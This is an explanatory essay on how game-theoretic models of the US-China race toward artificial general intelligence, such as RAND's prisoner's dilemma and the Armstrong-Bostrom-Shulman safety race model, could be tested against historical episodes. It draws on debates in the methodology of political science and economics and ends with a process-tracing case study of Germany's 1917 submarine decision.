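# Testing Game-Theoretic Models of AI Politics Against Historical Cases

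## The models and what it means to test them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for each party depends on what the others choose. It developed alongside nuclear strategy. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research institute. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the same tools to the competition among companies and states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable systems. Much of this writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. These writers use small models to argue that the competitors will race, that they can agree to hold back, or that they will deter one another.

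No AGI race has run to its end, so the obvious place to look for evidence is in past races for the atomic bomb, ballistic missiles and satellites, and in other episodes where rivals had to choose between speed and caution. Political scientists disagree about whether such episodes can support or undermine a formal model and, if they can, how to use them.

The choice of model matters for policy because different games call for different remedies. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The article called the situation facing both labs and countries "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that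 mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, restraint is never rational for a player who considers only its own payoff. Both descriptions can therefore fit the same rivalry only if something outside the simple game, such as repeated dealings, changes the incentives.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a small game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, to give policymakers a neutral common basis for separating the dangers of the technology itself from those created by competitors' incentives. The distinction matters because international agreement might remove dangers of the second kind. More generally, political scientists use models to explore causes, to work out how results shift when conditions change, and to find the circumstances in which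 an outcome should occur, according to Clarke and Primo's *Modernizing Political Science*.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A stylized model is a deliberately simplified mathematical description of a strategic situation. It has a few players, a few choices for each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values the result of each combination of choices. The modeler also sets parameters, such as the value of being first or the harm from a catastrophe. Solving the model means finding its Nash equilibria, or equilibria for short. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though the result can still be bad for every player.

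In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or betray the other (defect). Each suspect ranks the four results in the same order, from best to worst: betraying a silent partner, mutual silence, mutual betrayal, and staying silent while the partner betrays. Each gets a better result by betraying, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual betrayal, which leaves both worse off than mutual silence.

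Swapping the top two places in that ranking, so that each player likes mutual cooperation best, produces a coordination game, which some authors call a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium because nobody gains by leaving it. Mutual defection remains one too, because nobody wants to be the only cooperator. An agreement to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma needs rewards or punishments strong enough to change the payoffs, whereas in a coordination game each side needs only enough confidence that the other will keep to the agreement.

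### RAND's two-country game

The model of Abraham and colleagues can produce either game, depending on its parameters. Two countries each make a single, simultaneous choice between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive a payoff A. The other receives B, its share of the benefits once the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the baseline country still develops AGI with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for the misuse of AGI, loss of control over it, or conflict between great powers.

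The table gives one country's expected payoff for each pair of choices. The last two columns use A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, with a harm of 10 in the first and 15 in the second. These numbers are only illustrative, and which numbers would be defensible is a separate dispute.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
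| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 72 | 67 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 48 | 43 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 60 | 55 |

The main result comes from comparing a country's payoffs from acceleration and from the baseline. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating changes the country's payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, because the country gains a better chance at the larger prize but causes the harm. If the rival accelerates, the harm occurs whatever the country does, so c drops out and accelerating changes its payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B). This change is positive whenever first place is worth more than second.

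The type of game therefore depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger or smaller than the harm c. With the numbers above, it equals 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the harm is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because acceleration yields 72 rather than 70 when the rival holds back, and 60 rather than 48 when the rival accelerates. If the harm is 15, a country that accelerates while its rival holds back gets 67 instead of 70, so mutual restraint is stable and the game is a coordination game. But mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases. With a harm of 15, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 55 by accelerating and 43 by holding back, and increasing c does not change that gap of 12.

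"Stable" is thus a weak word here, because restraint still depends on how much each country trusts the other. Let q be the probability that a country assigns to its rival holding back. Accelerating gains the country 12 either way but loses it c if the rival was holding back, so restraint is the better choice only when q × c is more than 12. If the harm c is 15, q must be above 80 percent; if c is 24, above 50 percent; and if c is 120, above 10 percent. Two countries that agree the danger is large will therefore still accelerate if each is sure enough that the other will. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

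They also study a version played in rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and both countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose each can respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently from the next round on, a strategy called a grim trigger. If the interim returns are the same at either pace, the condition for cooperation simplifies to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With p = 0.9, the threshold drops from 12 to 1.2. A harm of 10, which made the single-shot game a dilemma, is now well above the threshold and sustains cooperation, because a one-round head start has only a one-in-ten chance of mattering, while the retaliation it provokes is likely to last until AGI arrives. This result assumes that each country promptly notices when the other speeds up. Nobody can therefore classify a real rivalry from its payoffs alone, because how often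 the rivals choose and what they can see of each other matter as much.

Other authors combine the same few elements differently. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the type of game depends on the probability of catastrophe. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

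### Safety, enmity and information in a technology race

The RAND game allows only two levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which caution varies continuously. In this model, n teams each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for all teams.

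The results depend mainly on two parameters. The first, µ, measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when µ is 5 a reckless team gains little on an able one, and when µ is below 1 recklessness can outweigh any difference in ability. The second, e, measures enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it does not care who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

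Armstrong and colleagues solve this game under three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. They argue that the first case was close to the truth for AI research at the time, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The probabilities of disaster below come from putting numbers into their formulas.

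| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The first three rows show the claims people usually cite the paper for. Going from two teams to five raises the danger under every condition, and halving the enmity lowers it wherever there was any danger to begin with. Information makes things worse. When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it takes only 30 percent of full precautions and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. The danger is therefore greatest in close races. When each team knows only its own capability,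 weak teams take risks and strong teams can be careful, so a reckless winner emerges only if every team is weak.

The last three rows show the limits of these claims. With moderate enmity and a low µ, the risk is lower when capabilities are public (42 percent) than when they are private (56 percent). With µ at 5 and capabilities private, five teams are slightly safer than two, because it is less likely that all five are weak. In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than under the alternatives. The popular lesson that knowing more about one's rivals is dangerous holds over much of the range, but not all of it.

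It also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call this a strong assumption and relax it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their two-state version, luck also affects the outcome, and a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how reliably the leading state wins. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]. At m = 0 each state has an even chance, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the rule that Armstrong and colleagues used. In one setting with high enmity (µ of 1.44, enmity of 0.9), public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6, and less dangerous when m is below 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

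### Four things that history could test

Testing one of these models against history can mean testing any of four parts: its assumptions, its mechanism (the chain of beliefs and choices by which a cause is supposed to produce an outcome), its comparative statics (claims about how outcomes change when one parameter changes), and its predicted outcomes (what the players will do). The first three parts follow Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine (2016), who in *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models* separate a model's assumptions from its implications, and divide the implications into claims about the causal process and claims about how two quantities vary together. This report adds the fourth. A model can do well on one part and badly on another.

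Every assumption in a small model is literally false, so pointing out a falsehood achieves nothing by itself. According to Lorentzen and colleagues, the best criticism replaces a disputed assumption with one that is closer to the facts of the case and that significantly changes the model's conclusions. The RAND game has at least one assumption whose replacement would change its conclusions this much. Its payoff tables include the harm c if either country accelerates, even when the cautious country reaches AGI first. If the harm followed only when an accelerating country won, holding back against an accelerating rival would lower the chance of catastrophe. The gain from accelerating against such a rival would fall from 12 to 12 − 0.3c, so mutual acceleration would no longer be an equilibrium once c passed 40. The record of past weapons programs could help settle whether a loser's haste has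 in practice endangered everyone, for example through accidents during development.

Other assumptions in the RAND game can be checked in the same way. The game treats each country as a single decision-maker that sets the pace for its companies, and it gives both countries identical estimates of the benefits and risks. Abraham and colleagues list the shared estimates among the simplifications they would like to relax, along with equal payoffs, simultaneous choice and the restriction to two players. The model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit, and that whoever has the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second assumption affects the conclusions, so it is worth checking.

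Evidence from inside a case is most useful for testing a model's mechanism, because different games can produce the same behavior. Two countries that both accelerate may be in a prisoner's dilemma or stuck in the worse equilibrium of a coordination game. An observer who sees only the racing cannot tell which, but the governments' reasoning would differ. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a government accelerates whatever it believes about its rival, so convincing proof of the rival's restraint would not change its decision. In a coordination game, the decision depends on that belief, so the same proof should lead the government to slow down. Minutes, intelligence estimates and private letters sometimes show what leaders thought their rivals were doing, and occasionally what they did when they learned that they had been wrong. Such records can also test a more specific prediction from the model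 of Armstrong and colleagues. If its account of public information is right, a leading program that discovers a close competitor should give up precautions it would otherwise have kept, and people in the program should mention the competitor when they explain why.

Testing comparative statics takes more than one case, or one case that changes over time. In the RAND model, restraint becomes easier to sustain as the shared harm grows, as the gap between first and second prize narrows, and as acceleration buys a smaller advantage. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, danger rises with enmity, and usually with the number of teams. Testing these predictions doesn't require knowing that c is 15 rather than 10, only that it was higher in one period than in another. Predictions of this kind are also where the models most plainly contradict each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic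 Risk* (2025) presents a race in which the loser has no prospect of control, so even a slim chance of winning safely is better than coming second. In that game, a larger shared catastrophe deters no one and widens the range of conditions under which rational players deploy AGI even though the risk-adjusted value of doing so is negative. Evidence on whether governments slowed down as they came to believe a technology was more dangerous would favor either this model or RAND's.

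Emery-Xu and colleagues have begun this kind of comparison. They sort four nuclear and space episodes by whether the laggard was close to a capable leader or far behind, and by whether capabilities were public or private. They report that the laggard's risk-taking fits their model in all four. But each combination has only one episode, so any other difference among the episodes could explain the pattern just as well.

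Predicted outcomes are the least revealing part of these models to test. If c is below the threshold, the one-shot RAND game predicts only that both countries accelerate. If c is above it, both may accelerate or both may hold back. Since no one can measure c for a past rivalry with much confidence, a race fits the model whatever c was, and mutual restraint fits it if c was above the threshold. Leaving aside equilibria in which countries choose at random, the one-shot game does exclude a lasting situation in which one country accelerates and an equally placed rival knowingly holds back. A historical case of that kind would count against the game, provided that the two countries' payoffs really were alike. Political scientists have long known that multiple equilibria make models hard to test. The 1999 textbook *Methods and Models* covers the problem in its chapter on predictions, and covers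 a model's premises in the chapter *Evaluating Assumptions* (1999).

The model of Armstrong and colleagues is hard to test for a different reason. Its main output is a probability of disaster, and one race that ends safely is weak evidence of whether the risk was 4 percent or 40. Even at the 42 percent in the first row of the table above, five independent races would all end without a disaster about 7 percent of the time, and there are few historical races to count. The safety levels that the teams choose are easier to test, because a program leaves traces of the tests it skipped and the warnings it overrode, whether or not anything went wrong afterwards.

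## The view that models are aids to reasoning and need no historical test

Some theorists think it is a mistake to test a model by its predictions, so the difficulty of testing race models would not trouble them. Kevin Clarke and David Primo, political scientists at the University of Rochester, argued for this view in their book *A Model Discipline* (2012). They criticized a routine that had become standard in their field, in which researchers propose a model, deduce a hypothesis from it, test the hypothesis on data, and count the result for or against the model.

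Part of their case is logical. Clarke and Primo (2013), in *The Modeling Enterprise in International Relations*, argue that if a model's assumptions are true, its conclusions must be true too, and nobody needs to test them. If the assumptions are false, the conclusions may still be true, so checking them shows nothing about the model. Political scientists know that their models always include false assumptions, such as that a state is a single rational actor. Clarke and Primo add that researchers can never compare a theoretical model with data directly. They must first decide what counts as an arms race, how to measure it and what statistical relationship to fit, and the result is another simplified model, often a fragile one. Clarke and Primo see no reason to reject the theoretical model because the statistical one disagrees with it.

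They prefer to ask whether a model is useful, and they borrow a comparison with maps from the philosopher Ronald Giere. An old map of the Boston subway puts the neighborhood of Mattapan south of the city of Braintree, though it is actually to the north, and riders still find their way with it. LSE's *A Model Discipline* (2012), a review of the book, gives the example of subway, highway and road maps of one city, none of them truer than the others. Models can likewise be useful without predicting anything. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, Primo pointed to models in which wars start because the leaders of each country have different information. He thinks these models yield no real predictions but help explain why countries fight wars that do them so much harm.

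The logical argument shows only that a test cannot establish whether a model is true. Nobody who builds a two-country game thinks it is literally true, and people can still test whether it is useful. The subway map can misplace Braintree because riders don't use it for compass directions, but a map that showed a nonexistent transfer station would leave them stranded. Clarke and Primo themselves suggest evaluating the map by giving it to riders and asking whether it helps. Nobody can do that with a model of the race to AGI, because no government has been through one, and past races are the nearest substitute. Clarke and Primo also accept that researchers can ask which of several rival explanations is strongest on the available evidence, so their position allows historical evidence when the question is which of several models explains a case best.

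### Fables, credible worlds and analogies

Several economists have defended untested models on similar grounds, though they differ on how much such models can tell us. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein claims the least for them. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006), he compares a model to a fable, an imaginary story that leaves out distracting detail to make a point about life. He writes that such models "are not meant to be testable".

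One of Rubinstein's examples shows why a game theorist might not want models judged by their predictions. Two players each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, and then whoever named the higher one pays $5 to the other. A player who names $299 against $300 ends up with $304, so each wants to undercut the other slightly, and the only equilibrium is for both to name $180. Rubinstein put this game to people invited to his lectures at nine universities in six countries. About 13 percent chose $180, and more than half chose $300. The equilibrium is a poor forecast of these choices, though it is still instructive as a fable about undercutting. But Rubinstein accepts that, if models are defended this way, very few in economic theory can support serious advice. He declined to help when people asked him to plan political negotiations.

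Robert Sugden, another economist, wants more from models than this, arguing in *Credible Worlds* (2000) that model-building is only a game unless it eventually tells us something about the real world. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Coins of two kinds lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if, say, fewer than a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. The coins form sharply separated blocks, although quite mixed neighborhoods would satisfy the rule. This result holds for checkerboards, but believing that real cities become segregated in the same way is an inductive leap, like expecting Cleveland to be segregated because Baltimore and Philadelphia are.

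Sugden thinks we can make that leap with more confidence if the result survives changes in the model's details and the model describes a world that could be real, much as the events of a realistic novel could have happened. He admits that he cannot fully say what makes a model credible, but one of his criteria is that its assumptions fit what we know about causes in the real world. So his defense of models depends on evidence, and a race model with an implausible account of how governments decide would not meet his standard.

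Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013), in *Economic Models as Analogies*, treat a model as a theoretical case, alongside experiments and historical episodes. An economist with a new problem compares it with all of these and gives most weight to the most similar. They argue that a model used in this way "cannot be wrong" if its mathematics is right. An official thinking about AI would compare the present with both the RAND game and the race for the atomic bomb, and ask which it resembled more. A weakness of this method is that nobody has to say in advance what counts as similar. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments yield testable claims only once someone fixes a rule for similarity and a rule for using it. They also observe that economists can apply such models to remote problems without risking the reputation of their theory. If an analogy can fail without consequences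 for its author, it should not persuade others very much.

These positions differ from that of Milton Friedman, who also defended models with false assumptions. On the usual reading of his 1953 essay on the methodology of economics, false assumptions about individuals do not matter as long as the conclusions about markets are roughly accurate. This reading conflicts with Clarke and Primo's position because it makes prediction the only thing that counts, leaving a model that predicts badly with no other defense. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, warns that the essay is inconsistent enough to support several positions. Rubinstein (2017), in *Comments on Economic Models, Economics, and Economists*, takes the opposite view to Friedman's and says that tests of a model should focus on its assumptions rather than its predictions.

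The RAND game is harder to defend on Rubinstein's view than on Friedman's. Someone following Friedman would ask whether past rivals accelerated, and the game can fit that answer with almost any payoffs. Rubinstein's view would lead them to ask instead whether governments set the pace of development and whether one country's haste endangers both.

### What a model can establish without data

Even without historical evidence, a model can show that a conclusion follows from stated premises, or expose a gap in an argument that sounded complete. Sugden notes that Schelling thought very simple models could discredit claims beginning "It stands to reason that". The RAND game, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that two governments will slow down if both see a grave danger in going fast, since mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the shared harm.

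Algebra also helps others catch mistakes in prose. In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues write that their model can become a game of chicken, in which each country prefers to do the opposite of its rival, if the cautious country is more likely to develop AGI first and coming second is worth more than coming first. These conditions cannot produce a game of chicken. For example, if the cautious country's chance of coming first, x, is 0.7, and first place is worth 40, second place 100 and the harm 10, the payoffs are 70, 72, 48 and 60, exactly as in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section. The two changes cancel out because accelerating makes a country more likely to come second, which is now the better outcome. The slip does not affect the report's main result, and Abraham and colleagues consider the case unrealistic anyway.

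A model can also show how much depends on a single assumption. If second place is worth more than first but accelerating still makes first place more likely, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, and there is no race. The RAND game also assumes that the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and Abraham and colleagues note that changing this would change the game. For example, the original numbers (first place worth 100, second place 40, and x equal to 0.3) could be kept, but with a harm of 10 if one country accelerates and 25 if both do. If the rival holds back, a country then gets 72 by accelerating and 70 by holding back. If the rival accelerates, it gets 45 by accelerating and 48 by holding back, which makes this a true game of chicken.

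Abraham and colleagues can fairly call their model "mathematically neutral" in these senses. Someone who wants the United States to race and someone who wants it to slow down should both accept the algebra. They can then work out whether they disagree about the size of the danger or the value of being first.

However, choosing what to put into the model is not neutral. The RAND game has no option to sabotage a rival or to build the technology jointly, and it reduces every danger to one number that is the same for both countries. Some evidence also suggests that a formal presentation affects people's judgment. Rubinstein asked Israeli students how many of a company's 196 workers it should keep during a recession, when profits would be highest with 100. Among mathematics students who saw the expected profits in a table, 16 percent chose 100. When students saw a formula with the same maximum,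 about 75 percent chose 100, with little difference between mathematics and economics students. Many of those who chose 100 later said that a real vice president would lay off fewer people, so they knew there was a trade-off. The formula still seems to have pushed students toward maximizing profit. Students answering a questionnaire are a poor stand-in for governments, but a payoff table for an AI race could similarly steer officials toward whatever it includes.

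### From the game to advice

Clarke and Primo's defense would cover the RAND report if it contained only algebra, but Abraham and colleagues also discuss the United States and China. They argue that the two countries can cooperate only if they have robust ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. Their reason is that in all the games they analyzed, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. That is true of their games under the assumptions they consider realistic. Using it as advice requires assuming that the real rivalry resembles one of those games, which algebra can't show.

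The conclusion depends heavily on the added premise. The table shows a country's best choice when it is certain what its rival will do. It covers three versions of the game, each played once, which use the same numbers as before and differ only in the harm.

| Harm if one accelerates | Harm if both accelerate | Game | If the rival holds back | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | Accelerate (72 against 70) | Accelerate (60 against 48) |
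| 15 | 15 | Coordination game | Hold back (70 against 67) | Accelerate (55 against 43) |
| 10 | 25 | Chicken | Accelerate (72 against 70) | Hold back (48 against 45) |

Verification gives each country good reason to believe that the other is holding back. As the previous section explained, this favors restraint in the coordination game but changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In a single game of chicken, it can undermine restraint, because a government that would have held back for fear that its rival was accelerating learns that it can safely accelerate. The advice to invest in verification may well be right, and repeated dealings make it more plausible, but the case for it depends on facts about the United States and China that are not in the model.

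Abraham and colleagues do offer some support from outside the model, citing nuclear arms control agreements and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of how recognizing a grave danger can lead adversaries to restrain themselves. But this is a historical claim about why governments signed those agreements, and it could be wrong. Abraham and colleagues do not test it.

A writer can't consistently exempt a model from testing and still use it to give advice. In *Models in Economics*, Ingrao makes a similar complaint about economists who claim the standing of a hard science while treating their models as fictional stories. Rubinstein's position is at least consistent, since he gives up offering advice from models as well as testing them.

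### Choosing among models

The economist Dani Rodrik offers a way to keep using models to give advice in *Economics Rules* (2015), which Rubinstein reviewed and quotes at length. Rodrik thinks of economics as a growing library of models, each of them "a model, not the model", and holds that what is true in one setting may be false in another. An adviser therefore needs skill in picking the right model for the setting. John Maynard Keynes had said much the same in a 1938 letter, describing economics as a science of thinking in models joined to the art of choosing relevant ones. On this view, an adviser should ask whether the prisoner's dilemma or the coordination game fits the United States and China now, rather than which is the correct model of technology races in general.

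That is more sensible than asking whether a model is true, but it still requires evidence. Rodrik writes that a model's relevance depends on "the realism of its critical assumptions". He also describes economists checking a model's immediate implications against the real world, with methods that range from anecdote to statistics. Both checks test a model's fit to one setting rather than the model in general. Rodrik concedes that choosing well is partly a craft, and that graduate programs pay little attention to it. Lorentzen and colleagues regard Rodrik's problem as a more concrete version of their own, which is judging whether a model is a useful guide to a particular case.

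Some of the evidence for choosing among AI race models can come from the present. Researchers can study today's institutions to learn whether Washington and Beijing control the pace of their companies, and how soon each would notice if the other sped up. Whether a second hasty program adds to the danger is partly a technical question. But the three games in the table also differ in how a government responds to good evidence that its rival is holding back, and studying the present is unlikely to settle that. Officials may not know what they would do, and those who do know have reasons to misstate it, so researchers have to turn to the records of past governments that received such evidence.

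## The view that a model's mechanism should be traced through individual cases

Process tracing means using evidence from inside a case, such as minutes, letters and diaries, to judge which explanation of its outcome is right. It is a natural way to find out how past governments reacted to news about their rivals, and Lorentzen and colleagues argue that it suits formal models especially well. Anyone who writes down a game has to specify who chooses, in what order, with what information and with what aims, and a researcher tracing a process tries to recover the same things from the record. Statistical tests, by contrast, usually show only whether an outcome varies with some cause.

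Many modelers already use this kind of evidence. Lorentzen and colleagues surveyed the articles on international relations and comparative politics that six leading journals published between 2006 and 2013 and that presented a formal model. Of the 182 articles, 128 had an empirical part, and 72 of those offered qualitative evidence, averaging two and a half pages. About 23 percent of the articles used it to justify an assumption, and 18 percent included a detailed case study.

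Modelers often apologize for their case studies. In a 2006 article on political barriers to industrialization, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson spend four pages on the histories of particular countries and call their interpretations "necessarily speculative". They then write that there is direct historical evidence that their mechanism was important. Lorentzen and colleagues think a case study that supports such a claim needs no such disclaimer. They attribute these disclaimers to the lack of agreed standards and offer a checklist.

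### What to look for in a case

The checklist starts with assumptions. Under the rule introduced earlier, a replacement assumption must fit the case better and change the model's conclusion. The rule is a compromise between Friedman's advice to ignore assumptions and the demand that assumptions fit the facts, which no simplified model can meet.

The second half of the rule limits which false assumptions are a reason to change the model. The RAND game assumes that both countries value first place equally. Suppose the records of a past race showed that the two governments valued it differently. With the earlier numbers and a harm of 15, each country gains 12 by accelerating, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If one country values first place at 200 instead of 100, its gain rises to 32, it accelerates whatever its rival does, and restraint is no longer an equilibrium. If it values first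 place at 80, its gain falls to 8, and mutual restraint and mutual racing both remain equilibria. Either discovery would show that the assumption was false, but only the first would be a reason to change the model, because only the first changes the equilibria.

A researcher can also test a model's implications about the steps between cause and outcome, by checking either one step in many cases or many steps in one case. Thad Dunning took the second approach with his model, in which oil money protects democracy in very unequal countries because it pays for public benefits that the rich would otherwise have to fund. He found that rich Venezuelans did not object to generous public spending while oil revenue was high. When the revenue fell, politics split along class lines, and the populist Hugo Chávez eventually came to power.

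Evidence like this is useful only if it fits one explanation better than another. An earlier model by Acemoglu and Robinson implies that the rich in a very unequal democracy will fear redistribution, with or without oil, so the calm of the rich during the boom years favors Dunning's model. Lorentzen and colleagues complain that modelers often present evidence consistent with their own explanation without asking whether it fits a rival explanation equally well, particularly when nobody has stated the rival explanation mathematically.

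Careful measurement is also on the checklist. A researcher with only a few cases can measure each important quantity in several ways, check whether the answer changes, and publish the measurement rules. Ready-made datasets seldom allow this, and they almost never record what leaders believed.

### How much a document should count

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four ways evidence can test an explanation, building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, while failing weakens it only slightly. A straw-in-the-wind test slightly raises or lowers confidence in an explanation, and passing a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest.

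Collier illustrates these tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", about the killing of a racehorse trainer. A man named Simpson carried a possible murder weapon, so he passes a hoop test and remains a suspect. The curried mutton that a maid brought to the stable is smoking-gun evidence for a different claim, that the plan to drug the stable boy began in the trainer's household.

The same tests apply to the coordination game. In this game, unlike in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a government's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The coordination explanation would fail a hoop test if complete records showed that leaders never asked what the rival was doing. It would pass a smoking-gun test if the minutes of a meeting showed ministers deciding to slow down because they had learned that their rival had done so.

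Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, and separately Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, have restated these tests in terms of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The researcher estimates how likely a piece of evidence would be if the model were right, and how likely it would be if a named rival were right. Suppose the coordination game and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma each start with a probability of 0.5. Ministers do not always write down their reasons, and archives lose papers, so the chance of finding the minute might be only 0.3 even if the coordination game is correct. If the prisoner's dilemma is correct, the chance might be 0.02. Finding the minute then raises belief in the coordination game to (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 0.94. Failing to find it lowers that belief to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.98), or about 0.42.

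The table repeats the calculation for all four tests, with illustrative probabilities and the same starting belief of 0.5.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the model is right | Chance if the rival is right | Belief in the model if found | Belief in the model if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
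| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The four tests differ only in degree, and the strength of a smoking gun comes mostly from the small number in the third column, which is the chance of finding the evidence if the rival model is true. If a government in a prisoner's dilemma might well have written the same minute for another reason, such as to please an ally, that chance could be 0.1 instead of 0.02, and finding the minute would raise belief in the coordination game only to 0.75. The result also depends on the starting probability. Even with the chance at 0.02, someone who initially gave the coordination game a probability of 0.1 would reach about 0.63 after seeing the minute.

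These numbers are judgments, and two careful historians could disagree about each of them. Collier makes the same point without the arithmetic. Simpson's timid manner rules him out if timid people never kill savagely, but it is only weak evidence of his innocence, a "straw in the wind", if they occasionally do. Writing the probabilities down shows where the historians disagree, though it doesn't settle the dispute.

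### Germany's submarine decision in 1917

On January 9, 1917, Germany's leaders decided on unrestricted submarine warfare, in which their submarines would sink ships around the British Isles regardless of neutral countries' rights. They expected this to bring the United States into the war, and in April it did. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) explains the decision with a model and then traces the model through the documents.

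Leaders in the model care only about staying in office, which they do if more than half of the people whose support they need are satisfied with how the war ends. Suppose a leader needs half of the territory and money at stake to stay in office but expects to end up with 30 percent. Settling for 30 percent means certain removal. A strategy that brings either 60 percent or nothing, with equal chances, has the same average result and gives the leader an even chance of staying in office. The leader would even prefer a 40 percent chance of getting 60 percent and a 60 percent chance of getting nothing to settling, although that lowers the country's average result to 24 percent. Leaders who are safely above the threshold avoid risk.

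The enemy can prevent such a gamble by offering good enough terms. In this game, it offers them only if the war's outcome matters more to its own leader's supporters than to the supporters of the leader who might gamble.

Goemans and Fey list the conditions the historical record must meet for the model to fit. The war's outcome must have mattered more to the survival of Germany's leaders than of Britain's, and the expected outcome must have threatened only Germany's leaders. Both sides must have known that Germany could gamble and how much was at stake. Germany's leaders must have gambled because nothing else could keep them in power, and the British must have preferred to let them gamble rather than make the concessions needed for peace.

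The evidence on the first three points is good. Germany's ruling class refused to share power with the workers and planned instead to reward them with annexed land and payments from the defeated countries. British leaders could offer the vote, and the reform they passed in 1918 more than doubled the electorate. By late 1916 German politicians and generals doubted that they could win by existing means, whereas the British chief of staff told the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, that victory was certain if Britain did the right things. The British cabinet heard on December 28 that an unrestricted submarine campaign was likely. Field Marshal Hindenburg summed up a meeting of German military leaders on January 8 with the words "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions."

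The last point is harder to establish. The documents show that Germany's leaders knew they were gambling, so the model passes a hoop test. But leaders who cared only about their country might have gambled too. General Ludendorff wrote that defeat seemed inevitable if the war went on, and a patriot who believed that would also have accepted a long shot. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence that the leaders were thinking of their own positions when they chose submarine warfare. Goemans and Fey show that generals, industrialists and intellectuals feared an "insufficient peace", and that many Germans thought it would bring down the monarchy. But they rely heavily on the judgment of later historians to link this fear to the submarine decision.

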